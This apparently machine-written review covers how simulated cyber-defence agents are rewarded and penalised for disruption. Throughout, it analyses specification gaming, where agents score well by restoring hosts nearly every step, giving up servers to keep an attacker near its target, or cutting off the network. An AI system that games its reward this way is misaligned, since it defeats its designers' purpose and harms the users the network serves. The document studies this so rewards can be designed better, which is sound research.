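# Degenerate strategies learned by cyber-defence agents under disruption penalties

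## How simulated network defenders are trained and charged for their actions

Autonomous cyber defence is the attempt to build software agents that protect a computer network without human intervention. Such an agent reads the alerts, decides which machines an intruder may control, and cleans, rebuilds or disconnects them. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning in a simulator, but some newer ones are general-purpose language models that receive a written description of the network. Both kinds are scored with a numerical reward. In the widely used simulators, this reward includes a disruption penalty, which is a deduction for defensive actions that interfere with people's work.

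These are research systems. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of one of the main benchmarks, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) report knowing of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Companies mostly automate their responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reimage a machine when a known signature appears. Human operators handle most incident response by going through the events that monitoring software raises, according to Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. Nobody can let an untrained agent experiment on a working network during a live intrusion, so nearly all the evidence about learned defenders comes from simulators and small testbeds.

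### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a number comes back, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted, so that the quantity to maximise is

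E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where γ, the discount factor, lies just below 1. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, use 0.99. At that setting a penalty a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value, so an agent has some reason to pay now to avoid a disaster later. Apart from this total, nothing in training tells the agent what a network is for.

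The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an "actor" neural network to choose actions and a "critic" neural network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. After a batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the policy, because large changes tend to undo what the agent has already learned.

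Designers also choose between dense rewards, which give many graded penalties or bonuses, and sparse rewards, which are given only in a few specified states, for example +1 for every step on which the attacker holds no machine. Most of these simulators come with dense rewards, which speed up learning because almost every step provides feedback. However, dense rewards require designers to set the relative sizes of the penalties, such as how many hacked laptops count as much as one rebuilt server.

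### One time step in CAGE 2

Researchers call these simulators cyber gyms. Among those for a single defender, one of the most popular is CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions that run on a simulator named CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the set-up and the entries. The network belongs to a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets:

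- a user subnet with five ordinary machines;
- an enterprise subnet with three servers and the defender's own machine;
- an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running and is the attacker's target.

Firewalls block direct movement from the user subnet to the operational one, so the attacker (the "red" agent) has to go through the enterprise servers first. It begins every episode with a foothold on one user machine, and the defender (the "blue" agent) can never remove it from there. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the permanent foothold rules out trivial defences. Presumably, the defender could otherwise clean that machine on the first turn and have nothing left to do.

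At the start of a step the defender has an observation of 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four show whether the host looks quiet, scanned or exploited, and two show what level of access the attacker seems to have. The picture is incomplete, and some of it is wrong. As *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains, a "green" agent stands in for the ordinary users and sets off false alarms. The defender then picks one of 145 actions, which are host-by-host versions of a short menu:

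- Sleep does nothing.
- Monitor sweeps the whole network for suspicious activity, and Analyse looks closely at one host.
- Decoy actions set up fake services on a host, which slow an attacker down and give it away.
- Remove evicts an attacker who has only user-level access.
- Restore returns a host to a known clean state and evicts the attacker whatever its access.

In each step, the simulator carries out the attacker's move, then the defender's, and calculates the reward from the network's state after both moves. Bates and colleagues (2026) point out that an intrusion the defender undoes within the same step therefore does not affect the reward. The competition limits runs to 30, 50 or 100 steps.

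Remove and Restore differ because of how an attack unfolds. The attacker finds the hosts on a subnet, finds the services on a host, exploits one of them, escalates to administrator access, and finally, on the operational server, disrupts the service. A successful exploit usually gives only user-level access. Escalation always succeeds when attempted, and Remove no longer works after it. The defender therefore has to detect the intrusion in the short time between exploit and escalation to use Remove, the gentler action.

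CAGE 2 scores defenders against only three scripted attackers. "B-line" has prior knowledge of the network's layout and takes close to the shortest route to the operational server. "Meander" has no prior knowledge and tries to take administrator access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. The third script does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a quiet network alone. The scripts are easy to tell apart. Foley and colleagues noticed that an attacker that scans two different hosts in the first four steps must be meander, and built a defender that uses this to choose between two specialists. They also warn that a defender trained against b-line risks overfitting to its path.

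Much of the later work uses MiniCAGE, a lightweight rewrite of CAGE 2. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) released it with a debugged copy of CAGE 2 in *CybORG++*, and report that it runs up to about a thousand times faster when many copies run in parallel. To check that the game was still the same, they ran six pairings of simple defenders and scripted attackers for 500 episodes each in both versions, and the rewards matched almost exactly.

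### The price lists

CAGE 2 computes the defender's reward at every step as

R = −0.1 × (hosts held − 1) − (servers held) − (1 if the defender used Restore) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server)

"Held" means that the attacker has administrator access, and the −1 in the first bracket offsets the foothold that the defender cannot clear. No term is positive, so the best possible score is zero. The six entries at the top of Kiely and colleagues' results table lost roughly 11 to 14 points over a hundred steps against b-line. One disruption of the operational server deducts nearly as many points as a strong agent loses in a whole episode, and a dozen Restores deduct about the same number.

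The formula has no term for the users. The agent loses one point for using Restore, whether the host is a little-used laptop or the operational server, and whether or not anyone was working on it. It loses no points for using Remove, Analyse, the decoys or Sleep.

Yawning Titan, the other gym relevant here, is much more abstract. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced it as a flexible simulator for arbitrary network layouts. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which compares several of these tools, describes its networks as simple graphs with a single type of node. The attacker either holds a node or does not, and there are no subnets of named services to learn about. Yawning Titan's default reward is longer than CAGE 2's and has many special cases. The table shows the part that Bates and colleagues reproduce.

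| Event | CAGE 2 | Yawning Titan (published part) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a host | −1 | −1 |
| Isolate a host | no such action | −10 |
| Reconnect a host | no such action | 0 |
| Add a decoy service or deceptive node | 0 | −8 |
| Reduce a host's vulnerability | no such action | −0.5, plus a bonus of 4 × the reduction |
| Make a node safe | no such action | −0.5 |
| Scan or monitor the network | 0 | 0 |
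| Do nothing | 0 | +0.5 |
| Attacker holds hosts | −0.1 per ordinary host and −1 per server, each step | −1 per host, once it holds more than 30% of them |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 | no such event |

Bates and colleagues call the Yawning Titan values arbitrary and find no clear justification for them. Their criticism seems fair. The penalty for isolating a node is exactly ten times the penalty for rebuilding it, a ratio that may suit some networks but is applied to every node on all of them. For their own experiments they wrote a simplified version with penalties of 0.5 for Restore, 0.25 for a decoy, 0.1 for doing nothing and 1 for each compromised node, including the first. Inaction therefore carries no penalty in CAGE 2, earns a bonus in Yawning Titan and is penalised in the simplified version.

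### How CAGE 4 charges for lost work

The fourth challenge, released in February 2024, sets penalties differently. *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official description from TTCP (a defence-research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States), gives the rules. The setting is now a military base with two deployed networks, a headquarters and a contractor's network. One blue agent defends each of the two security zones in each deployed network, and a fifth defends the whole headquarters. Nobody defends the contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold. The number of machines varies between episodes, and an evaluation episode lasts 500 steps.

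Analysing a host or setting up a decoy now takes two steps, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. An agent cannot start another action until the current one finishes. Blocking traffic between zones, which CAGE 2 did not offer, takes one step.

Every host has a simulated user who does local work or tries to reach a service elsewhere. The team loses points when that work fails, when a user reaches a service that the attacker has compromised, and when the attacker disrupts a host. A host is unavailable during a Restore, so its user's work fails. Blocking traffic carries no penalty until a user needs the connection. The attacker's presence on a host also carries no direct penalty, unlike in CAGE 2, where the defender loses points for every step that the attacker has administrator access.

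Penalties vary with place and time. An episode has a planning phase and two missions, one for each deployed network. In the planning phase, each piece of local work that fails in an operational zone loses the team one point. During that zone's own mission it loses ten, as much as a disruption by the attacker. A Restore there takes the host offline for five steps, and each attempt its user makes to work in that time loses the team another ten points. Blocking traffic in that zone carries no penalty for failed connections to services during its mission, because the mission rules already cut the zone off from every other network. This is roughly what a sensible commander would want, and it differs from a flat penalty per action.

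The published tables list no penalty for Restore itself, but Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point each time an agent uses it.

The users also trigger false alerts with about 1% of their actions, so the defenders cannot treat every alert as an attack. Occasionally a user opens a phishing email and lets the attacker in, so the defenders cannot assume that a zone they have cleaned will stay clean.

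### Why designers charge for disruption

If CAGE 2 did not penalise Restore, a defender would have little reason to use Remove, because Restore works wherever Remove does and also works after the attacker has escalated privileges. The defender would also have little reason to check whether there was an intrusion or how far it had gone, since it could keep rebuilding machines regardless. In a training environment that allows isolation, isolating every machine would be safer still. Both policies keep attackers out, but no organisation could work under either of them.

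False alarms make this worse. Rice and colleagues observe that a security team detects intrusions through alerts that are mostly noise, and that isolating a host or restoring it from an image has a downside whether or not an attacker was there. A defender that responds to every alert will therefore spend much of its time interrupting people whose machines were fine. Bates and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, explain the one-point penalty in CAGE 2 as a penalty for disrupting benign users.

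Some penalty for disruption seems justified, because the defender's job is to keep the attacker out while the network goes on working, and a reward that counts only intrusions leaves out the second part. Setting the size of the penalty is harder. A flat penalty for each action is simple and gives the agent immediate feedback, but it is a guess at the harm. It also fixes how long a compromise a Restore must prevent before the action improves the agent's total reward. Penalising lost work, as CAGE 4 does, reflects the harm more closely. However, it makes the consequences of an action harder to learn, since the penalty depends on what the users happened to be doing and may arrive several steps after the decision.

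### Defenders built on language models

A language-model defender is scored with the same reward, but it receives text rather than a string of bits: a description of its role, the actions available, and the latest alerts. It replies with the name of an action and a target, which connecting software passes to the simulator. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) puts such agents into CAGE 4, where the team loses points if the simulated users cannot reach their resources. The model may never have trained on that reward. Unless the prompt states the penalties, they enter only when the experimenters compute the score afterwards, and the model's caution or haste comes from its general training and the wording of its instructions. The penalties are therefore a likely cause when a PPO agent restores the same server forty times, but they may have had no influence on a language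 model that does the same.

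## When a defensive strategy counts as degenerate

A defensive strategy is degenerate when it does well on the specified reward through behaviour that defeats the designers' purpose. An agent that restores the same server forty times may have learned such a strategy because it is the best available policy for its reward, or the agent may be badly trained. More training might help a badly trained agent, but it will not fix a degenerate strategy, which calls for a different reward or simulator.

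This is a case of specification gaming, AI researchers' term for meeting an objective literally without achieving its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly.

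In network defence, the equivalent is to keep attackers out by cutting everyone off. Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, note that a defender whose only goal is to protect its targets, or "flags", could maximise its reward by shutting off the whole system at once. They anticipated this strategy but did not observe it, because they penalised defensive measures from the start of training.

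A defensive strategy is degenerate if it scores well but defeats its own purpose, and if the same behaviour causes both. A defender that scores well because it detects intrusions early, but also wastes a few decoys, is imperfect rather than degenerate.

### Policies that only look degenerate

An under-trained policy fails the first condition because it scores badly on its own reward. This is easiest to see when the best possible score is known. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) studies when to rebuild the servers behind a web service, and some versions of the problem are small enough to solve exactly. In one version, the lowest achievable cost was 0.18, but the strategies from one optimisation method had an average cost of 0.77. That method did not converge, probably because its settings were poorly chosen. Such a controller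 may well rebuild servers at strange moments, but the objective does not favour this behaviour.

In larger simulators nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers have to judge the cause of odd behaviour by how it changes as the agent's reward improves. If the behaviour fades, insufficient training is the likely cause, but if it becomes more pronounced, the reward function is the more likely cause.

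An overfitted policy scores well on the reward and serves its purpose, but only against the attacker it trained with. Kiely and colleagues warn that training a single CAGE 2 defender against one attacker produces a policy that performs poorly against the others. One entry in their results lost about 17 points over a hundred steps against the b-line attacker and about 58 against meander, while the top entry lost about 14 and 17. Overfitting would produce a gap like that, although the scores alone are not enough to establish the cause. Changing the attacker is enough to expose an overfitted defender. A degenerate policy, which may also be overfitted, already fails its purpose under the conditions it trained in, and training it against a wider range of attackers will not necessarily fix that.

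The last behaviour that can be mistaken for a degenerate strategy is a drastic action that the situation warrants. Rebuilding a server during the working day disrupts work, but leaving an intruder on it may do more harm. Telling a warranted action from a wasteful one requires some account of when a disruptive action prevents more harm than it causes.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a defender suspects that an attacker holds a particular host, and has to decide whether to restore it. Five quantities matter:

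- p is the probability that the host is compromised.
- l is the penalty for each step on which it is compromised.
- T is the expected number of clean steps that a Restore buys before the attacker returns or the episode ends.
- V is the later loss that the Restore prevents elsewhere in the network.
- c is the price of the Restore.

If the defender waits and the host is compromised, it loses l on each of the T steps, plus V. If the host is clean, waiting loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p(lT + V). Restoring has the price c in either case, so restoring beats waiting when

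p(lT + V) > c

In CAGE 2, c is 1, and l is 0.1 for an ordinary host and 1 for a server. If V is zero, an ordinary host that the defender knows is compromised must stay clean for more than 10 steps to outweigh the penalty for one Restore. At p = 0.5, it must stay clean for more than 20. The corresponding thresholds for a server are more than one step and more than two. Discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step changes little, since an ordinary host at p = 0.5 then needs 23 clean steps instead of 21.

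In a 30-step run, a Restore after the tenth step cannot save more points than it loses on a user host with a 50% chance of being compromised, because fewer than 21 steps remain. The benefit is smaller still against a persistent attacker, which usually needs two steps to regain administrator access after a Restore. If the attacker returns immediately and the defender does nothing further, T is about two. Restoring a host that is certainly compromised then saves two points on a server but only 0.2 on a user host, against a one-point penalty for the Restore.

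Bates and colleagues point to the same ratio, in which one Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of a compromised user host. They argue that it biases agents towards restoring servers, and they see this bias in trained agents that restore constantly. They also object that neglecting user hosts leaves the attacker closer to its target, because it has to go through those hosts to reach the operational server.

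That objection is about V, and setting V to zero is indeed a strong assumption. Disruption of the operational server carries a penalty of 10. If restoring a compromised user host lowers the chance of that disruption by ten percentage points, V is 1, which offsets the Restore penalty and makes any clean time a net gain. An agent can learn this only if it experiences enough disruptions in training to connect them with a compromised host it ignored many steps earlier. It can learn much more easily from the per-step penalties.

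The rule is a simplification in other ways too. Foley and colleagues note that even a valid restoration occasionally fails in CybORG, so the left-hand side should include the probability of success. More importantly, the defender can take only one action per step, so restoring a host means giving up the alternatives, and often the best of these is to look more closely. Suppose a host has p = 0.5, Analyse gives a definite answer, and the attacker gains nothing else from the delay. Restoring immediately incurs a penalty of 1. Analysing first, and restoring on the next step only if the attacker is there, has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (0.1 + 1) = 0.55 for a user host and 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1 for a server. Analysing first is therefore better for a user host, while for a server the two choices are equal.

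Despite these gaps, the general form of the rule has formal support. Hammar and Stadler treat recovery as a version of the machine replacement problem, which in operations research concerns when to replace equipment that may have worn out. Their controller cannot observe directly whether a server is compromised, so it calculates the probability from the alerts so far. It balances how long intrusions last against how often it recovers the server. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an optimal strategy is to recover the server exactly when this probability reaches a threshold. One assumption is that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion. Where that fails, they say, a threshold can still come close to the optimum, but they cannot guarantee it.

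They also prove that if the system rebuilds every server on a fixed schedule, the threshold never falls between one scheduled rebuild and the next. The break-even rule explains this, because a Restore shortly before a scheduled rebuild adds few clean steps that the defender would not have had anyway. T is therefore small, and the evidence has to be stronger. The end of a training episode should have much the same effect on T, but there the effect is an artefact of training, since real networks keep running after step 100.

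### How the price selects the policy

Rearranging the inequality shows that a Restore is worthwhile when the probability of compromise exceeds c / (lT + V). The table gives this threshold for several values of c, using the CAGE 2 penalties for compromised hosts and assuming that a Restore keeps the host clean for 20 steps and prevents no loss elsewhere.

| Price of a Restore | Restore an ordinary host when p is | Restore a server when p is |
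|---|---|---|
| 0 | above zero | above zero |
| 0.5 | above 25% | above 2.5% |
| 1 (the CAGE 2 price) | above 50% | above 5% |
| 2 | never | above 10% |
| 20 | never | never |

When Restore carries no penalty, any suspicion justifies using it, and a defender with nothing better to do should rebuild something on every step. At moderate penalties, the defender should restore only on stronger evidence, because acting on weak evidence loses more than it saves. Once the penalty reaches lT + V, the defender never acts, even when it is certain of a compromise.

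The boundaries between these regimes depend on the host. With a disruption penalty of 2, an agent should leave an intruder on a laptop indefinitely but rebuild a server that has only a 10% chance of being compromised. Setting a single penalty for the whole network may therefore make the same agent reckless on some hosts and paralysed on others.

Nyberg and Johnson seem to have had the upper boundary in mind when they set their penalties. Their defender incurs a penalty of 1 for each active defence on every step, whereas CAGE 2 penalises each Restore once. They set the penalty for a lost flag at 1.5 times the total time the attacker would need to complete every step in the attack graph. They said they wanted losing a flag to be worse than switching on a defence at the very start.

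An agent can reach either extreme without making a mistake. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) shows this in a small model with three states (normal operation, under attack and security failure). The defender always knows the current state and can wait, take a defensive action that sometimes stops the attack, or reset the system. The best policy is always one of three, which differ only in what the defender does during an attack: wait for the attack to succeed and then reset, defend, or reset immediately. Which is best depends on the costs and probabilities.

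If resets always work, waiting beats an immediate reset when

c_A / c_R < p_A / (1 + p_A)

where c_A is the cost of one step under attack, c_R is the cost of a reset, and p_A is the chance per step that a new attack begins. With a new attack on one normal step in ten, on average, waiting wins once a reset costs more than eleven times as much as a step under attack. If the defensive action is expensive as well, waiting is the best policy overall. More frequent attacks strengthen the case for waiting, because each early reset buys less quiet time. This is the T of the break-even rule again.

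Kreidl wrote the paper in 2010, when journal reviewers rejected it as too simple to have much practical relevance, and posted it essentially unreviewed in 2025. The reviewers were probably right that nobody should configure a real network from it. But its simplicity is useful here because the model has no false alarms and no learning algorithm, so neither poor detection nor poor training can explain why its defender takes no action during an attack.

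In *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs*, Soikkeli, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) reach a similar conclusion in a more complex setting, where services depend on one another and the defender also bears the cost of recovering them. They find that containment can be effective, but that letting parts of an attack continue while concentrating on restoring services can cost less. Tolerating an intruder can therefore be sensible, which is one reason inaction alone is poor evidence of degeneracy.

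If constant restoring or complete inaction is optimal for the reward as written, a stronger algorithm will find it more reliably. Krakovna and colleagues note more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one may end up closer to what the designer wanted. A disruption penalty is meant to change the optimal policy, unlike potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing that policy. The designer therefore has to get the size of the penalty right and cannot rely on the algorithm to correct it.

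### Three hard cases

**A defender that sleeps because no attacker is active** is behaving correctly. When p is close to zero, the rule favours waiting for any appreciable disruption penalty. Kiely and colleagues report that almost all the CAGE 2 entries scored a perfect zero against the inactive attacker, and conclude that the agents recognised there was no threat.

That conclusion seems too generous. A score of zero shows that the agent never used Restore, the only defensive action that carries a penalty. An agent could get this score by using Remove on a different machine at every step, or it could be one that never restores anything under any circumstances. To tell whether an agent is saving Restore for when it is needed or would never use it, an evaluator has to look at the agent's actions as well as its score, and check what the same policy does when an attack begins.

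A defender that isolates a host during a real ransomware outbreak is following standard advice. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files and can spread from machine to machine. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises victims to isolate affected systems immediately. If several systems or subnets appear to be affected, it advises taking the network offline at the switch level, which is close to the shutdown that Nyberg and Johnson wanted to rule out. In terms of the rule, p is near one and V is very large, because every connected machine could be infected next.

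A policy that isolates machines on every alert will act correctly on the day of a real outbreak, but it is still degenerate. Degeneracy is a property of the policy across all the situations it is likely to meet, including the many days when the alerts are false. A single action, good or bad, is therefore not enough to show whether a policy is degenerate.

One reward that Bates and colleagues tested in Yawning Titan deducts one point for each compromised node and nothing for a Restore. The simulator has no users to interrupt, so restoring causes no downtime. If the purpose is to keep the number of compromised nodes low in that simulator, restoring a node at every step is a legitimate solution.

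If the purpose is to produce a defender for a working network, the verdict changes, even though the agent's behaviour is identical. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the task specification, and on that view the simulator is as much at fault as the reward. Correcting the disruption penalty would help the agent, but nobody could work out the right penalty from the simulator, because it has no users to interrupt.

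Frequent rebuilding is also reasonable in some real systems. Hammar and Stadler describe services that run as several copies on separate machines, some of which rebuild the copies on a fixed schedule whether or not there has been an alert. They consider this inefficient, but it need not interrupt the service, because the remaining copies can keep running as long as too many aren't down at once. Whether constant restoring is a fault therefore depends on how it affects the people who use the network.

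### The operator test

All three cases depend on the difference between the penalty the reward assigns to an action and the harm that action does to the network. This suggests a practical test of whether the operator would still prefer the policy if someone measured the harm its actions actually cause.

Judging which policy an operator would prefer requires alternatives to compare. The natural ones are the organisation's existing playbook, a policy that does nothing, and other trained agents with somewhat lower rewards. An evaluator would run every policy through the same attacks and quiet periods, and record what the operator cares about: working time lost, services that users could not reach, and what the attacker managed to do. The policy with the best reward is degenerate if it does worse than one of the alternatives on these measures because of the actions that earned it the reward.

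A hypothetical example shows how large the reversal can be. The persistent attacker described earlier retakes a server two steps after every Restore. Under CAGE 2's penalties, each Restore avoids 2 penalty points and incurs 1, a net gain of 1, so an agent does well by restoring the server repeatedly. Now suppose measurements show that a Restore takes the server out of action for five steps, the time it takes in CAGE 4, and that the operator considers a step without the server as bad as a step with an intruder on it. The penalty for a Restore should then be 5, which turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 3. The operator would prefer a defender that keeps the attacker out some other way, or even one that waits. The agent calculated correctly, but the penalty it was given was too low.

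An under-trained policy can also fail this test, so the evaluator has to check the reward first. A failure suggests a problem with the specification if the reward is good, or with training if it is poor.

The result of the test depends on the network. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. Operators will also disagree about the harm. A company whose laptops sit idle overnight may be happy with a policy that rebuilds them at the slightest suspicion, while a hospital that needs every workstation at 3 a.m. would be right to switch the same policy off.

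## Restoring hosts at almost every step

Most of the measurements of constant restoring come from Bates and colleagues, whose 2026 paper counts the actions trained defenders take at each step of an episode. They were testing whether sparse rewards train better defenders than dense ones, but their counts also show that agents restore machines on most steps under nearly every reward they tried, including rewards that penalise restoring.

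### Five rewards in two simulators

The study used five reward functions in Yawning Titan and four of them in MiniCAGE.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
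| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | not used |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | the default CAGE 2 reward |

Only the last row charges for Restore: 0.5 points in Yawning Titan, under the simplified price list described earlier, and 1 point in MiniCAGE.

Each Yawning Titan network is a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. The attacker enters at a fixed node, attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds, and does nothing on the other steps. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in an extended version of the game, place a decoy. In MiniCAGE, the defender can take every CAGE 2 action and faces the b-line attacker, which heads straight for the operational server.

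For each setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents separately and ran each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They mainly used PPO with default hyperparameters. Because totals from different reward functions are not comparable, they also gave every agent a ground truth score, where lower is better. This score is the largest number of hosts compromised at any point within a time step, averaged over the steps, so it includes intrusions that the defender undoes before the step ends.

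### Yawning Titan: 100 Restores in 100 steps

When the defender moved second, agents with either the sparse positive or the sparse positive-negative reward restored a node on all 100 steps.

Restoring hosts at almost every step was the best policy available. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *Less is more?*, an earlier and shorter study, that the attacker takes a node on 90% of steps before the defender can respond, so no defender can average fewer than 0.9 compromised nodes. The agents that restored constantly averaged 0.90. On the 50-node network, all 25 runs with each of the two rewards reached that limit.

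The attacker did nothing on about ten steps per episode, so the Restore had nothing to undo on those steps. Training gave the agents no reason to skip it, because skipping it would not have raised the reward.

Agents that lost half a point for each Restore used it 81.29 times per episode, compared with 88.40 for agents with the dense negative reward, which doesn't penalize Restore. Given their scores, the agents with the Restore penalty were probably not showing restraint. They lost about 658 points on average across the network sizes, whereas an agent that restored the right node on every step would finish each step with a clean network and lose only 50 points in Restore penalties. The agents with the dense negative reward lost about 493 points, when the same strategy would have lost them none.

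The break-even rule also favours restoring. If there is a 90% chance that the attacker has just taken a node, and the penalty is 1 for every step it holds one, waiting loses at least 0.9 points on average, while restoring loses 0.5. The penalty for restoring was too small to make any Restore worse than waiting, so the agents that restored less had optimised their reward poorly and were under-trained by the earlier definition.

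The sparse positive reward does not inherently favour Restore either. When the defender moves first and has decoys, agents trained with that reward place about 99 decoys and restore hosts 0.63 times per episode.

### MiniCAGE: which machines the agents restored

MiniCAGE is a better test of the disruption penalty because the defender has alternatives to restoring hosts. Under the default reward, Remove, Analyse and the decoys carry no penalty. The table gives averages per 100-step episode for the PPO agents.

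| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restores** | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |
| on user hosts | 62.93 | 62.86 | 6.67 | 16.31 |
| on enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 5.18 | 4.76 | 57.36 |
| on the operational server | 0.38 | 7.15 | 17.17 | 11.91 |
| **Removes** | 15.39 | 10.63 | 14.29 | 3.34 |
| **Decoys** | 7.51 | 7.15 | 15.58 | 5.73 |
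| **Attacker gains privileged access** | | | | |
| to user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| **Disruptions of the operational server** | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| **Ground truth score** | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |

The agents penalised for using Restore used it most. They also used Remove least, although the penalty gives them a reason to prefer Remove wherever it works. Agents with the sparse positive reward, which penalised neither action, used Remove more than four times as often.

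The default reward did change which machines the agents restored. About 81% of the default agents' Restores were on the enterprise servers and the operational server. The break-even rule predicts this bias, because one clean step on a server offsets the penalty for a Restore, while a user host needs ten.

Under the sparse positive reward, an agent receives nothing while an intruder is on a user host or a server. B-line has to take a user host before it can go any further, so agents with this reward have a strong incentive to stop it there, and about 95% of their Restores went to user hosts.

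The attacker's access follows the same pattern. It gained privileged access about 34 times per episode against the default agents, about 30 of them on enterprise hosts or the operational server. It did so about 22 times against the sparse positive agents, nearly always on user hosts, which are the least useful to an intruder.

Bates and colleagues also criticise the use of the same default penalty for different kinds of machine. An enterprise server and the operational server both carry a penalty of 1 per step, although an attacker on the operational server is one action away from disrupting it. The three ordinary operational hosts carry the same 0.1 penalty as a user host, although they're closer to the target. B-line never touches those three hosts, so that error had no effect here, but an attacker that used them would find them poorly defended.

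### A case for each reward

The default reward did better at preventing disruption of the operational server, the event that matters most to the factory. Its agents allowed 0.03 disruptions per episode, or about one every 33 episodes, compared with 0.28 per episode for the sparse positive agents.

The two groups also failed differently. The attacker gained privileged access to the operational server about eight times per episode against the default agents, but they almost always removed it before it could do anything. It rarely gained that access against the sparse positive agents, but it disrupted the server nearly as many times as it got in. These agents had probably seen too few such intrusions in training to learn a response, and their reward gave them no extra reason to protect the server once the attacker had left the user subnet.

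The average ground truth scores are close, at 1.29 compromised hosts for the sparse positive agents and 1.41 for the default agents, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of cases, the default agents do better, with 2.0 compromised hosts compared with about 3.1 for the sparse positive agents. An operator who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes could reasonably choose the default agents.

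Bates and colleagues describe the sparse agents as more sparing with Restore. The sparse positive agents do use it less often than the default agents, but still on two steps in three. They made about three Restores for each time the attacker gained privileged access, slightly more than the default agents' two and a half. Neither policy looks economical, although this ratio is only a rough guide because a well-timed Restore prevents the next escalation and so lowers the count it is divided by.

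The sparse negative agents made by far the fewest Restores but were the worst defenders, allowing almost five disruptions per episode. The number of Restores is therefore not good evidence of how well an agent defends.

### Does the default reward favour keeping the attacker near its target?

Bates and colleagues offer two explanations for the default agents' behaviour. The sparse agents' occasional disasters may be an exploration problem that better tuning would solve. Alternatively, the best way to protect the operational server above all else may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker "stuck" near its target. They consider such a defence untenable in a real network. It leaves the intruder among the company's servers for most of the episode, and one missed response would let it reach the factory.

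If the second explanation were right, this would be a clear case of a degenerate strategy, because the agent would be getting the best score from the specified reward by giving up machines it was supposed to protect. The scores on the default reward only weakly support that explanation. The default agents lost 0.99 points per step on average, compared with 1.01 for the sparse positive-negative agents and 1.37 for the sparse positive agents. However, the default agents had the largest median loss, at 1.09 compared with 0.96 and 0.97. So the sparse-reward agents, which confined the attacker mostly to the user subnet, typically did slightly better on the default reward than agents trained on it. Their averages were worse because of a minority of very bad results.

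The default agents look worse when compared with entries in the original competition. They lost 0.99 points per step, or about 99 points per episode, of which about 86 were Restore penalties. The leading entries that Kiely and colleagues evaluated lost 11 to 14 points against the same attacker over the same number of steps, so they can't have restored hosts more than 14 times on average. The weakest entry against b-line in their results lost about 54 points.

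One of those leading entries analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it could escalate. Two others relied on decoys, which take the defender one step to set up and usually hold the attacker for at least two. A much better policy than constant restoring is therefore possible under the default penalties, but the MiniCAGE agents did not find it.

The two simulators match closely but are not identical, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Emerson and colleagues found that the original simulator did not reliably count every kind of exploit towards the penalty, which may have made the competition entries' scores look better. This is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap, and differences in training are a likelier cause. Foley and colleagues, whose defenders lost about 13 points against b-line, trained them for 10 million steps and added a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The MiniCAGE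 agents were trained for 2.5 million steps with standard settings.

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and looked for eleven methodological pitfalls. The most common, found in 71.2% of the papers, was failing to show that the policy had finished learning.

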